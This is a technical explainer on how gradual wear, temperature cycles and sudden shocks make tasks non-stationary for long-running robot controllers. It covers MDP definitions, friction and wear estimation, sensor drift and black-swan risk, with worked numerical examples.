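# Gradual wear and sudden shocks as sources of non-stationarity in deployed robots and other long-running systems

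## What it means for a task to be stationary, and how it stops being so

A task is stationary when the same action in the same situation always has the same likely consequences and the same value. If either changes over time, the task is non-stationary. The distinction matters most for machines that run for months or years, because engineers usually train or tune a controller under one set of conditions and then leave it to work under whatever conditions follow.

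In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) use a robot arm that repeats one motion as an example of a task that only seems stationary. As wear accumulates in the arm's joints, its accuracy drifts, although nobody has changed the job. They offer the arm as an illustration, without measurements, but it is useful for defining terms.

### States, actions and the two rules

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves through trial and reward, supplies the standard vocabulary. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cycle. At each decision time, the controller receives the state, a set of variables that describe the system's current condition, such as the angle and speed of every joint in an arm. It then selects an action, such as a torque for each motor. The controller receives a reward, a number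 that is higher for better outcomes, and the system moves to its next state. The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose actions from what it observes.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these pieces with two rules. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The reward rule R(s, a) gives the reward for taking that action there. "Markov" means that the current state and action must include everything from the past that affects what happens next. If two arms have the same recorded state and take the same action, but one overshoots because its gears are loose, the state is missing information about the gears.

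Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, call an MDP stationary if, for every state, action and next state and at every time step t,

Pₜ(s′ | s, a) = Pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) and Rₜ(s, a) = Rₜ₊₁(s, a).

A stationary task can still be noisy. If a gripper drops one part in a hundred today and drops parts at the same rate in five years, the drops don't make the task non-stationary. A rise to two in a hundred would, because it changes the transition probabilities P.

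Suppose, for example, that a joint turns at speed ω under motor torque a, with friction proportional to speed. Over a short time Δt the speed changes by (a − bω)Δt / I, where b is the friction coefficient and I the inertia. Take I = 1, Δt = 0.1, a speed of 2 and a torque of 1, all in standard units. When b is 0.1, the speed rises to 2.08. When wear has pushed b up to 0.5, friction cancels the torque and the speed stays at 2. The same state and action now lead to a different next state, so P has changed. Holding the speed at 2 takes a torque of 0.2 on the new joint and 1.0 on the worn one. Behdin and colleagues use a growing friction term of this kind in a simulated "Rusting Pendulum". R has not changed, but it would if the factory tightened its tolerances so that the same placement of the same part earned a lower reward.

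### Four patterns in time

Knowing that the rules change helps little without some idea of how they change. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) point out that learning is impossible in a world that can change arbitrarily, because it gives no consistent signal to learn from. Researchers therefore assume that the changes have some structure.

Drift is slow, continuing change. Khetarpal and colleagues limit its speed by requiring that a rule change by less than C|t − t′| between times t and t′, for some fixed constant C. Ordinary wear mostly fits this definition. When it does, yesterday's data are still nearly right today, and they become less useful at a known rate.

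A step change exceeds the limit on how fast the rules can change. The rules hold steady, jump, and then hold steady at new values, as when a collision bends a link. Fitting a new gearbox is also a step change, and although it improves the robot, a controller that had adjusted to the old gearbox will be miscalibrated for the new one. All data from before the jump are suspect, even if they are recent.

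Conditions can also recur. The taxi driver in Khetarpal and colleagues' example meets morning rush hour, lunchtime and evening rush hour every day, and a controller that updates greedily on the current period tends to lose what it learned about the others. Robot gearboxes go through a similar cycle as they warm and cool. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026), in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, cite earlier measurements in which a 50 K temperature difference changed friction parameters by 40 to 60%, and in which temperature changes moved the tool of a standard industrial arm by 0.441 mm. Cycles of this size can hide slow wear. Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, ran accelerated wear tests and found that uncertainty in temperature and load produced larger changes in friction than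 wear did, so a joint that is stiff on a cold morning may not be worn.

The remaining pattern involves no change in the rules. Suppose a part has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming on every cycle. An arm that runs 5,000 cycles a day will jam about once every 200 days, even though P stays the same throughout. In the logs, it looks as though something changed on the day of the jam. Lee and colleagues argue that some black swans, meaning rare and very damaging events that people treated as impossible, arise because people misjudge the odds in an unchanging world. Recent data are of little use against such events because they usually contain none.

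Which pattern applies depends partly on how long the system is observed. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), a stress test for robot controllers that work from images and written instructions, holds joint ageing fixed within each trial and makes the errors from heating grow linearly during it. An old joint behaves differently from a new one, but its behaviour is stationary over a trial lasting minutes and drifts over five years.

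Labels for slow change vary somewhat across the literature. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) reserves "gradual" for a transition in which old and new conditions overlap, and "incremental" for one that passes through intermediate stages. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists slowly degrading machinery as gradual. Under Cossu and colleagues' definitions, wear is closer to incremental, since a worn bearing does not alternate between its old and new condition.

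### Virtual and real drift

Some changes leave the policy adequate, and researchers who study changing data streams call these virtual drift. Virtual drift changes how often each input x occurs, P(x), but not how the correct answer y depends on x, P(y | x). Real drift changes P(y | x). Both terms cover sudden changes as well as slow ones, so "drift" has a wider meaning here than it did above.

If parts start arriving more often at the left end of the conveyor, the drift is virtual because the right motion for each position stays the same. Rising friction causes real drift because it changes the right torque for a given position and speed.

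Virtual drift can still do damage. Cossu and colleagues distinguish a "zoom-in" form, in which inputs concentrate in a region that training covered only thinly, from an "expansionary" form, in which they move into a region training never covered. In both, every old answer remains correct, but the learned policy may fail because it was only a rough approximation in that region or had no basis there at all. However, a detected shift in the inputs is weak evidence that the policy has gone wrong. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) screened a set of 590,000 financial transactions and found that 190 of its 428 input features had shifted significantly between the earlier and later parts, yet the fraud detector's performance showed no consistent decline.

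One also cannot tell the two apart from the output alone. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) gives the example of software that estimates flow in oil and gas production from other measurements. The same shift in y can come from new operating conditions or from an altered parameter in the plant, and distinguishing these causes requires both x and y.

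### Where the change comes from

Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of change after deployment. The first is the agent's own actions. For example, a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters its users' tastes. The second is change in the environment's dynamics for reasons outside the agent's control, such as seasons and ageing hardware. The third is change in goals, as people revise what they want from the system or what they permit it to do. The fourth is what they call emergent novelty, meaning sequences of actions and observations outside anything in training.

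This scheme classes wear as a change in environment dynamics, but the fit is imperfect because how fast a machine wears depends on how hard it works. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) models a machine that passes from "brand new" through successively worse levels to failure. The transition probabilities vary with the chosen operating condition, so a controller partly determines its own future dynamics. Khetarpal and colleagues' terms fit wear better. They call change passive when it is independent of the agent's actions, active when it depends on them, and hybrid when both kinds are present. Wear is hybrid because seals harden even on a shelf, while gear teeth wear under load.

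Shocks fall under two of the sources. The lasting damage from a collision is a change in dynamics, while the collision itself is emergent novelty if nothing like it occurred in training. Behdin and colleagues classify black swans as emergent novelty. This does not fit the formal definition well, because an event can be new to the controller while Pₜ = Pₜ₊₁ still holds. They can include novelty because they use a broader formalism, in which the next observation depends on the entire history and no history occurs twice. The broader definition captures what a deployed controller faces, but it loses the useful distinction between a changed world, which requires new data, and a misjudged one, which requires better estimates of rare events.

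### Wear as a hidden variable

In the friction example, P changed because b changed. If we add the friction coefficient b to the state, alongside angle and speed, the formula for the next speed is one fixed rule for both new and worn joints. If b itself grows according to a fixed rule that depends on use, the enlarged task is stationary, even though we have changed only the description and not the joint.

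Khetarpal and colleagues prove more generally that any MDP whose transition or reward rule varies with time can be made stationary by including the time t in the state. Because the agent does not observe t, the result is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only part of the state. This has little practical use, because no value of t ever returns, and without further assumptions, experience at one moment can't be used to predict the next. A wear level is far more useful because other joints and machines pass through the same values, so experience can carry over.

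Leaving such a variable out makes the rules appear to change. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a machine-repair simulation in which the controller observes whether the machine is healthy or degraded, but not its accumulated wear. As wear grows, a healthy machine becomes more likely to degrade and a repair becomes less effective. Someone who logged only the visible condition would conclude that the probabilities were shifting. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in causal terms: a shift in an unobserved cause can alter the relations among observed variables while every underlying mechanism stays fixed. So whether drift is real or virtual also depends on which variables the description includes. For example, the right torque for a given speed changes with gearbox temperature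 during the morning. This is real drift if temperature is unmeasured, but virtual drift if temperature is an input, because then only the mix of inputs changes.

This is why sensing and adaptation can partly substitute for each other. Standard industrial robots have no sensor for gearbox lubricant temperature, so Bauer and colleagues estimate it with a model of how heat flows from friction into the lubricant, through the housing and into the room. They correct the model with readings from a cheap sensor on the housing. On a test rig running between roughly 20 and 50 °C, their estimates had a mean error of 1.3 K. They intend to use the estimate in a compensation scheme that adjusts for temperature directly, without relearning each morning.

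Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, tested the idea on weakened joints, in simulation only. A network estimates from the last ten steps how much of its strength each joint retains, and the policy receives that estimate as an extra input. On flat ground, a simulated four-legged robot averaged a return of 36.07, against 18.22 for a policy trained on the same weakened joints without the estimate. The gain was much smaller for an arm picking up household objects, where success rose from 42.0% to 46.5%. The comparison policy also lacked the ten-step history, so some of the gain may come from memory rather than from the explicit health estimate. Either way, the policy with the estimate coped with different degrees of damage without any change to its parameters.

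The substitution works only if someone knows which variables to add, and one number for wear is unlikely to be enough. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* models ageing as uneven increases in friction, compliance (how far a joint flexes under load) and backlash (the free play between gear teeth). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the estimate for each joint with a single overall score, performance fell to 82.3% of the full method's. *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, a thesis, notes that even joint temperature and load typically go unmeasured. A machine can also wear beyond the range covered in training, into a region where the policy has no experience, which is expansionary virtual drift. The enlarged task is still stationary in theory, but the policy fails, so the controller needs new learning or the machine needs a repair.

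### Train-then-fix

Engineers train a policy for most deployed reinforcement learning systems, freeze it at deployment, and retrain it only when performance has become too poor. Behdin and colleagues call this practice train-then-fix. They count some of the field's best-known successes as examples, including the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for the plasma in fusion reactors. They argue that freezing worked in these cases because the environment was stationary or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was too brief or localized for much drift to appear. They also concede that some tasks never need further learning, such as checkers once a program has provably solved the game.

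Over a long deployment in a drifting world, train-then-fix produces a sawtooth performance curve. Performance starts high, declines as conditions move away from those in training, reaches a minimum set by human experts, jumps back up after retraining, then declines again. Behdin and colleagues draw this curve as a schematic, and its real shape depends on the machine and on how retraining works. In Dasari's simulations, the old model stays in use while its replacement is being trained and waiting to be deployed, so performance can keep falling after someone has decided to retrain.

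The trigger for retraining also matters. With models frozen between updates, Dasari found that retraining at fixed intervals worked better than waiting for an alarm, whether change was abrupt or gradual. Alarm-based retraining did better only when old conditions kept returning. The models were classifiers that received the correct answer straight after each prediction, which few robots do.

Data for retraining is also harder to collect from a robot than from a stream of loan applications. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Space-Sampled Value Decay* that an industrial plant usually has only one copy of each system, which may be changing at every step. Engineers therefore cannot collect data from many identically worn copies in parallel, and they cannot return the machine to last year's condition to check what the old policy would have done.

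## How wear changes the way a robot moves and senses

Few sensors in an industrial arm measure wear directly. At each joint, the controller usually receives the motor's current, which indicates its torque, and the motor's angle, which comes from a sensor called an encoder. In most arms the encoder sits on the motor side of the gearbox, so the controller calculates the link's angle by dividing the motor's angle by the gear ratio. Much of the wear happens beyond the encoder, where it makes the calculated angle wrong without changing the encoder's reading.

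### From the motor to the tool

The motor ages slowly. Its bearings roughen, which adds friction, and heat weakens the insulation on its windings. The cables that run through the joint often fail sooner because they bend every time the joint moves. A cable conductor that has begun to break causes intermittent faults, such as an encoder signal that drops out only in certain poses.

The gearbox converts the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The test joint in Bauer and colleagues' temperature study has a ratio of 185:1, so the motor turns 185 times for each turn of the joint. As gear teeth lose material, the free play between them, called backlash, grows. With 0.05° of free play at the output of such a gearbox, the motor turns 9.25° after each reversal before the link moves, and the encoder records all 9.25° as motion.

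Lighter arms often use strain-wave gears, in which an elliptical hub presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid toothed ring. These gears have very little backlash when new, but they twist under load. In the thesis *Joint Dynamics and Adaptive Feedforward Control of Lightweight Industrial Robots*, Madsen (2020) models this twist and its hysteresis, meaning that the twist depends on past loads as well as the present one. Wear and temperature change the joint's behaviour. If a joint loses a fifth of its stiffness, it twists 25% further under the same load and its natural frequency of vibration falls by about 11%, which may be enough to make a finely tuned controller oscillate.

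Grease keeps the metal surfaces in a robot's joints apart. Over time it oxidises, collects metal particles and leaks past hardened seals, which also let dust in. As the grease degrades, the controller has to supply more current for the same motion. Worn output bearings let the link tilt in directions that no joint encoder measures. Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024), in *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, quote a list of modelling errors that teams met in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for humanoid robots. The list includes bearing play in all six directions of motion, bending links, leaking hydraulic oil and ageing materials.

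An encoder can also lose its alignment with the joint, so that every reading is off by the same amount. According to *Industrial Robot Calibration Services*, a page from API Metrology, which sells such calibration, encoder reference points shift after a gearbox replacement or a hard stop. Installing a new gearbox to fix friction can therefore make the robot less accurate.

These faults are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Method and a control system for monitoring the condition* (Sjostrand, Blanc and Tavallaey, 2010), a patent for a robot-monitoring system, describes technicians who combine motor readings with what they see and their own experience, so diagnoses vary from person to person.

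### The torque equation and its friction term

Friction is the symptom that engineers have studied most, since they can measure it with the sensors the arm already has. The torque τ that a joint needs is approximately

τ = M(q) · dv/dt + C(q, v) · v + G(q) + F(v, L, T, w).

Here q is the joint's angle and v its speed. The M term is the torque needed to accelerate the arm's mass, the C term covers forces that arise from rotation, and G is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity. F is friction, which depends on speed v, load torque L, temperature T and wear w. *Condition Monitoring Of An Industrial Robot* (Sander-Tavallaey, Saarinen and colleagues, 2014), a patent application whose inventors include Bittencourt, gives a similar equation with further terms for damping and stiffness. In it, w runs from 0% for a new joint to 100% for a completely worn-out one.

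F can be measured by turning one joint at constant speed while the others stay still, so that the M and C terms vanish. Turning forwards then takes a torque of G + F and turning back through the same angles takes G − F, so half the difference is the friction, assuming it is equal in both directions. *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) checked this assumption on the base joint of a six-joint arm, where gravity has no effect, and measured 15.08 N·m in one direction and 14.99 N·m in the other.

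Repeating the test at several speeds gives a friction curve. For positive speeds, Zhou and colleagues fit it with

F(v) = F_c + (F_s − F_c) · exp(−|v / V_s|^α) + F_v · v^β.

At very low speed the surfaces touch at many small high points, and friction is close to its standstill value F_s. As speed rises, lubricant begins to separate them and friction falls towards F_c, at a rate set by V_s and α. The last term is viscous friction, the resistance of the grease, which grows with speed. Load, temperature and wear change the curve by changing these coefficients. The formula has a jump at zero speed, where friction reverses its sign, so it describes reversals poorly. *Learning-Based Adaption of Robotic Friction Models* (Scholl, Iskandar and colleagues, 2023) uses an extended version of the LuGre model as its baseline. This model smooths the jump by treating the touching surfaces as tiny bristles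 that bend before they slip.

Extra friction may not cause a visible error in the arm's path at first. When the joint lags behind its target, feedback raises the motor torque until the joint catches up, so wear can show up in the motor current before it shows up in the arm's path. Madsen built a controller that kept updating its friction model as the joint changed. It improved torque prediction by 84% but reduced tracking error by only 20%, probably because feedback was already compensating for much of the friction that the model missed.

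### How temperature and load disguise wear

Motor current also responds to changes other than wear. Zhou and colleagues measured friction curves as their arm warmed from a cold start, ran for about another day to reach a steady temperature, and then cooled. At speeds above 3°/s, friction fell as the joint warmed, with a large drop in the first hour. Warm grease is thinner, so temperature mostly affects the viscous term. When they attached weights of 2 and 5 kg, friction rose mainly at low speeds, where the metal surfaces are in contact. Early wear also appears first at low speeds, and at high speeds the effect of temperature masks it.

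As a hypothetical example, suppose that a new joint has 9 N·m of contact friction and that its viscous friction at 30°/s is 6 N·m when cold and 4 N·m when warm. Suppose also that viscous friction is proportional to speed and that either wear or a heavy part adds 2 N·m of contact friction.

| Condition of the joint | Friction at 3°/s | Friction at 30°/s |
|---|---|---|
| New, cold, no load | 9.6 N·m | 15.0 N·m |
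| New, warm, no load | 9.4 N·m | 13.0 N·m |
| Worn, warm, no load | 11.4 N·m | 15.0 N·m |
| New, warm, heavy part | 11.4 N·m | 15.0 N·m |

A technician who tested the joint cold when it was new and warm five years later, both times at 30°/s, would find no change because the warm-up would hide the wear. A test at 3°/s would reveal the wear, since temperature matters little at that speed. However, changing the speed can't separate the last two rows. If the arm now handles heavier castings than it did last year, its torque readings look like those of a worn joint. Testing it with an empty gripper or a known weight separates the two causes.

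Zhou and colleagues propose using this resemblance to flag a joint when its friction without a load matches that of a healthy joint carrying a certain weight. This spares the user a long and destructive wear test. Their check takes less than three minutes and needs no extra sensors. However, they tested it on an arm carrying weights, not on worn joints. The results show that the method can detect a change in contact friction whether the arm is cold or warm, but they don't show how much wear a 5 kg threshold corresponds to. At the wrist joint they tested, the method could not detect a 2 kg weight because the weight hung too close to the joint's axis.

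### Wearing out joints on purpose

Bittencourt and Axelsson measured joint friction at constant speeds during an accelerated wear test, in which engineers run a joint under high load and stress so that it deteriorates sooner than it would in a factory. Such a test can still take months or years, according to Zhou and colleagues. Bittencourt and Axelsson used the data to add a wear term to a friction model that already accounted for speed, load and temperature.

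They then ran the model in reverse. Given friction measurements F₁ to Fₙ at speeds v₁ to vₙ, a maximum-likelihood estimator picks the wear level under which those measurements would have been most probable:

ŵ = the value of w that maximises p(F₁, …, Fₙ | w, v₁, …, vₙ).

For each candidate w, the model predicts a friction curve, and the estimator compares it with the measured points. If the measurement errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the estimator chooses the w with the smallest sum of squared differences.

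If friction were measured at only one speed and the temperature were unknown, the wear estimate would be nearly useless, because a cold new joint and a warm worn one can give the same reading. Measuring at several speeds helps because temperature and wear change the friction curve at different speeds. Bittencourt and Axelsson therefore also calculated which speeds would give the most precise estimate from a test of limited length. In simulations and in three case studies with real data, their wear estimates were reliable even though the load and temperature were uncertain. This is consistent with their finding that load and temperature alter friction more than wear does, because the size of a disturbance matters less than whether it changes the curve in the same way as wear.

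A later thesis, *Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, also reports that wear can be clearly separated from large temperature and load effects. The main objection to the method is that someone must first wear out a joint of the same type to learn how wear changes its friction curve. Sander-Tavallaey and colleagues concede that an accurate model of all four influences is hard to build in practice, and they propose comparing the torques that a joint needs for the same task at different times. In one of their wear tests, they held the temperature constant and repeated a task 33 times, until the joint was due for maintenance. The spread of torque values was almost identical in the first two runs and clearly different by the end.

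That test was easier than detecting wear in a factory because the temperature was constant. The same group also simulated new joints and joints at 35% wear, which they considered critical, with temperature varying randomly across a range of up to 40 °C. Wear was easiest to detect within a narrow band of speeds, and giving more weight to torques measured in that band made detection much more reliable. When the temperature range was too wide, however, even this weighting did not reliably separate the effects of wear from those of temperature.

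Gearboxes can also fail in more than one way, which a single wear level does not capture. Nentwich (2022) used several datasets from accelerated wear tests to evaluate a monitoring system intended to detect different gearbox defects automatically.

### Estimating the lubricant's temperature

Knowing the temperature of the grease would remove one of the two disguises. The estimate by Bauer and colleagues, described above as a way to correct position errors, could serve here too. In their heat-flow model, the power entering the grease is the friction torque multiplied by the motor speed, and heat leaves through the housing in proportion to the difference in temperature:

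C_L · dT_L/dt = |τ_f · ω| − K_LH · (T_L − T_H).

T_L and T_H are the temperatures of the lubricant and the housing, ω is the motor speed, C_L is the lubricant's heat capacity, and K_LH measures how easily heat flows between the lubricant and the housing. A similar equation describes the heat flow from the housing into the room. The housing temperature alone is a poor estimate of the lubricant temperature, because the housing stayed about 10 K cooler during a steady run.

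The housing sensor was most useful when the model started from the wrong temperature. With the right initial temperature, the uncorrected model had a mean error of 0.8 K, compared with 1.3 K for the corrected versions. When Bauer and colleagues set the initial temperature 10 K too low, the uncorrected model was still off by 5 K after 13 minutes, while the corrected versions were off by a little over 3 K. They consider an error below 5 K good enough for correcting positions.

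The estimated temperature would tend to be too low in a worn joint, because the model calculates heat from the friction expected in a healthy joint, and a worn joint produces more. Cold grease is thicker, so the friction model would then predict high friction, and anyone using the estimate to look for wear would attribute some of the wear to cold. The housing sensor would limit this error but not remove it. Bauer and colleagues tested a single joint without a load, so the size of the effect is unknown.

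### From a joint error to a misplaced part

When wear causes a small angular error in a joint, the tool shifts in proportion to its distance from that joint. In an arm with a reach of 1.5 m, an error of 0.05° at the base joint moves the tip by 1.5 m × 0.05 × π/180, or about 1.3 mm. That is more than twice the error allowed by an assembly step with a tolerance of ±0.5 mm. The same angular error in a wrist joint 0.2 m from the tip moves it by only 0.17 mm, so wear near the base does far more harm.

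Heat can produce errors of similar size. Bauer and colleagues cite a measured error of 0.0006° per kelvin for a single joint. If that joint were at the base of the 1.5 m arm, a warm-up of 30 K would shift the tip by about 0.47 mm, which is nearly the whole tolerance, even without any wear.

If such an error is constant, as with a fixed encoder offset, a technician can measure it once and subtract it. Backlash has no single correction, because the link rests against one side of the gap or the other depending on the direction of motion and the pull of gravity. If a person guided the arm to each point by hand, any offset present at the time is included in the stored positions and cancels out, which does not happen with positions calculated from a drawing.

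Qiao and Weiss, in *Industrial Robot Accuracy Degradation Monitoring and Quick Health Assessment*, name welding, drilling, riveting and material removal as jobs in which a loss of accuracy matters especially. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where they work, has developed a quick test for this loss. The robot makes a series of programmed moves, and the test compares the positions and orientations it reaches with the intended ones, which takes as little as ten minutes (NIST, 2019). The test captures the combined errors from every joint and link, including those that no encoder registers, but it does not reveal their cause. To help identify causes, NIST has published position errors and joint data for a small Universal Robots arm at various temperatures, payloads and speeds. Qiao and Weiss (2018) used reference data of this sort to study how these conditions affect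 accuracy.

Some factories can make the check part of production. Schmitt (2018) describes an assembly system with tight tolerances, for which a failure analysis ranked wear of the robot's axes among the most important concerns. The robot moves in small steps above a built-in camera, which tracks its position independently of the encoders.

### Cameras, force sensing, grippers and batteries

A camera can also drift out of position. To convert a position in an image into a target for the arm, the controller needs the camera's exact position and angle. If vibration turns the camera's bracket by 0.1°, an object 0.8 m away appears about 1.4 mm from its true position. The arm then moves to the wrong place even though its joints are working correctly. A camera used to check the arm should therefore have a fixed mark in view, so that operators can tell a moved camera from a worn joint.

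Force sensors drift with temperature, and an overload can shift their zero point permanently. Many industrial robots lack them because of their cost, as Scholl and colleagues note, and instead estimate contact forces from the torque equation. The software predicts the motor torque for free motion and attributes any difference to contact, so it counts friction missing from the model as a contact force. If wear adds 2 N·m of friction at a joint and the tool is 0.5 m from the joint's axis, the software reports a false force of about 4 N. Operators can stop false collision alarms by raising the threshold, but then the arm stops only for harder collisions. According to Madsen, changes in joint behaviour impair safety and lead-through programming, in which a person teaches the robot by moving it by hand.

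Gripper pads wear smooth, harden and pick up oil. Two fingers holding a part by friction must each press with a force of at least mg / (2μ), where m is the part's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the friction coefficient of the pads. If μ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the force needed to hold a 1 kg part doubles from about 6 N to about 12 N. A gripper set to 10 N that held the part with new pads now drops it, although the arm's motion has not changed.

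As a mobile robot's battery ages, it stores less energy and its internal resistance rises. The higher resistance makes the battery's voltage drop further when the motors draw a large current, so the robot may not reach its former top speed under load, even though it performs gentle motions as before.

### Soft materials age without moving

Rubber, foam and other polymers age even when idle, as gearbox seals do, and sunlight speeds this up by breaking their molecular chains. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a foam manipulator pushed an object by repeating a fixed sequence of commands without sensor feedback. Sun exposure changed the foam until the same commands no longer completed the push.

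Soft materials also show strong hysteresis, which Chin and colleagues distinguish from non-stationarity. A foam finger bends differently depending on how it has just moved, but the relation between its recent movements and its response can stay fixed. A controller that receives the last few movements as input can learn this relation, whereas ageing changes it.

The group also built a more durable platform in which electric motors move soft plastic fingers. They used it to train a controller to turn a knob, and one training run went on continuously for 3.76 days. After roughly 125,000 sweeping movements over several runs, one finger failed at a hinge and came out of its housing, but replacing it was quick.

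### Years of little change, then rapid wear

Joint wear seldom advances at a steady rate. *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots* notes that it may take several years to become significant but can then develop rapidly. Wear can speed up because its effects make further wear more likely. Gear teeth often have a hardened surface over a softer core, which wears faster once exposed. Particles from worn teeth circulate in the grease and scratch other surfaces. Wider gaps let the teeth strike each other harder at every reversal, and extra friction heats and thins the grease, so it separates the metal less well.

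This makes it risky to extend a straight line through past measurements to estimate a part's remaining useful life, the operating time left before it reaches its failure limit. Suppose a joint has reached 6% wear after six years and needs service at 35%. At 1% a year, it appears to have 29 years left. If wear has just begun to double every six months, it will reach 35% in about 15 months.

Measurement error makes remaining life even harder to predict. If temperature and load cause an error of up to five percentage points either way, the true wear after six years could be anywhere from 1% to 11%. Straight-line extrapolation from these two values gives remaining lives of about 200 and 13 years, both far too long if the wear is accelerating. Models that treat wear as a random process can at least give a range of failure dates, but they also depend on a realistic assumption about how wear speeds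 up.

Accelerated tests used to learn the shape of the wear curve distort it to some extent, because high loads speed up the wear of gear teeth without ageing seals and grease by the same factor. A joint that wears out in six months on a test rig still has six-month-old seals, while a joint that wears out after ten years in a factory may have been running for some time on old, contaminated grease.

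## Sudden shocks and black-swan events

A shock can change a machine or its surroundings within a second, whereas wear usually leaves months to respond. What the controller should do next depends on which changes remain after the shock.

### What remains after a shock

Some shocks cause no lasting change. If someone bumps into a robot arm, the arm's state changes but the rules P and R do not, so the controller only has to bring the arm back to its path. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, call a system robust if its performance holds steady under known or bounded disturbances, and resilient if it returns to its earlier state after a shock. Either property is enough for this kind of shock. A controller that is still learning should largely ignore data from the bump, because those conditions no longer hold.

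Other shocks do lasting damage. A seized joint changes P, because torque at that joint no longer produces motion. A typical six-joint arm can place its tool at any angle over most of its working range. With only five working joints, it can still reach many of the same points but not at every angle, so the controller must plan its motions differently and give up some tasks. A dead sensor leaves the mechanics unchanged but hides part of the state, so the controller must estimate the missing value from other measurements or stop. If it keeps treating the sensor's last reading as current, it may apply more and more force because the error it calculates never shrinks.

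A shock can also change the conditions around an undamaged machine. Castings from a new supplier may be heavier or more slippery, which changes P and calls for new data or settings. A lower speed limit near people changes which actions are acceptable, and an engineer can enter it directly, without trial and error. A power cut is a temporary change, but the arm needs brakes that close when the current fails, and the controller must check the arm's position before restarting because the load may have slipped.

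A harmless bump and a bent link can look the same at first, because in both cases a robot arm is not where its controller's model predicted. The difference between prediction and measurement is called the residual. If it dies away within a second or so, the disturbance has passed, but if it persists, either the robot or its surroundings have changed.

### Taleb's black swan

Shocks also differ in whether anyone expected them. The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" for an event that a given observer did not expect at all, that has large consequences, and that people afterwards explain as if they could have foreseen it. He took the name from a bird that Europeans had assumed did not exist. Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, recount that when the Dutch skipper Antony Caen reported black swans in Australia in 1636, people at home doubted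 him. More than 60 years passed before Willem de Vlamingh brought specimens back.

An event can be rare and harmful without being a black swan. Many people called the Covid-19 pandemic one, but Vermeulen (2025) notes in *The black swan paradox* that Taleb himself rejected the label. Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer. A burst air hose may be familiar to every technician in a factory and still be a black swan for a controller whose model contains no hose.

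Santoli and Siebenbrunner use a stricter definition, under which a black swan is an event that the observer cannot imagine. They contrast this with the usual idea of uncertainty in decision theory, in which the probabilities are unknown but the list of possible events is complete. With a complete list, one can at least prepare for the worst event on it.

They also prove that unimaginable events must occur, but the proof depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that some event that occurs is so bad that the observer can imagine nothing worse. The second is that for every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs, which is doubtful for a robot because its energy and reach are limited.

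### An inspection that never seems worth its cost

Most black swans in a factory would be fairly ordinary failures. Suppose that stopping an arm for inspection costs 15 and always prevents a particular failure. Without the inspection, there is a 1% chance that the failure happens during the shift and causes a loss of 5,000. Skipping the inspection therefore costs 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 on average, so the controller should stop the arm every time. A controller that treats the 1% chance as zero calculates an average cost of zero and always skips the inspection, however large the loss would be.

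The controller's early results will probably look good. It has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 shifts without a failure, in which case it will appear to have saved 750. More than a third of such controllers would complete 100 shifts without a failure.

Inspection is worth its cost whenever the chance of failure exceeds 15 / 5,000 = 0.3% per shift, so a rough estimate of the risk is enough if it shows which side of that threshold the risk is on. Planning only for the worst case would make the arm stop for inspection every shift, even if the chance of failure were one in a million and skipping the inspection would cost only 0.005 on average, compared with 15 for inspecting.

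### The true, perceived and estimated task

Lee and colleagues describe errors of this kind with three versions of the same MDP. The true process has the real probabilities and rewards. The human-perceived process has the same states and actions, but a function w distorts its probabilities and a function u distorts its rewards. The agent infers the estimated process from data that already contain these distortions.

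More data brings the estimated process closer to the perceived process, but not to the true one. For example, if a logging program deletes every torque reading above some limit as sensor noise, including those caused by jams, a model trained on the log will never include a jam, even if the log covers ten years.

Lee and colleagues take the general shape of u and w from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people choose between gambles. For losses, u is steep near zero and flatter further out, so it exaggerates small losses and understates large ones. Suppose a manager perceives a loss of x as 40√x. The inspection cost of 15 then feels like 155, and the loss of 5,000 feels like about 2,830. Even with the right probability, the manager skips the inspection, because the expected loss from skipping it feels like only 0.01 × 2,830 ≈ 28, which is less than 155.

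For losses, w is S-shaped: it makes small cumulative probabilities smaller and large ones larger. Lee and colleagues apply it to P^π(s, a), roughly the share of time that a machine following policy π spends taking action a in state s. They call a state and action a stationary black swan if

R(s, a) − u(R(s, a)) < −C, and 0 < P^π(s, a) < ε although the perceived probability is 0.

C is a large constant and ε is a small one, so the event must be much worse than it seems, and it must be possible but seem impossible. With C = 2,000, the manager's view of the 5,000 loss meets the condition on cost, because −5,000 + 2,830 = −2,170, which is below −2,000.

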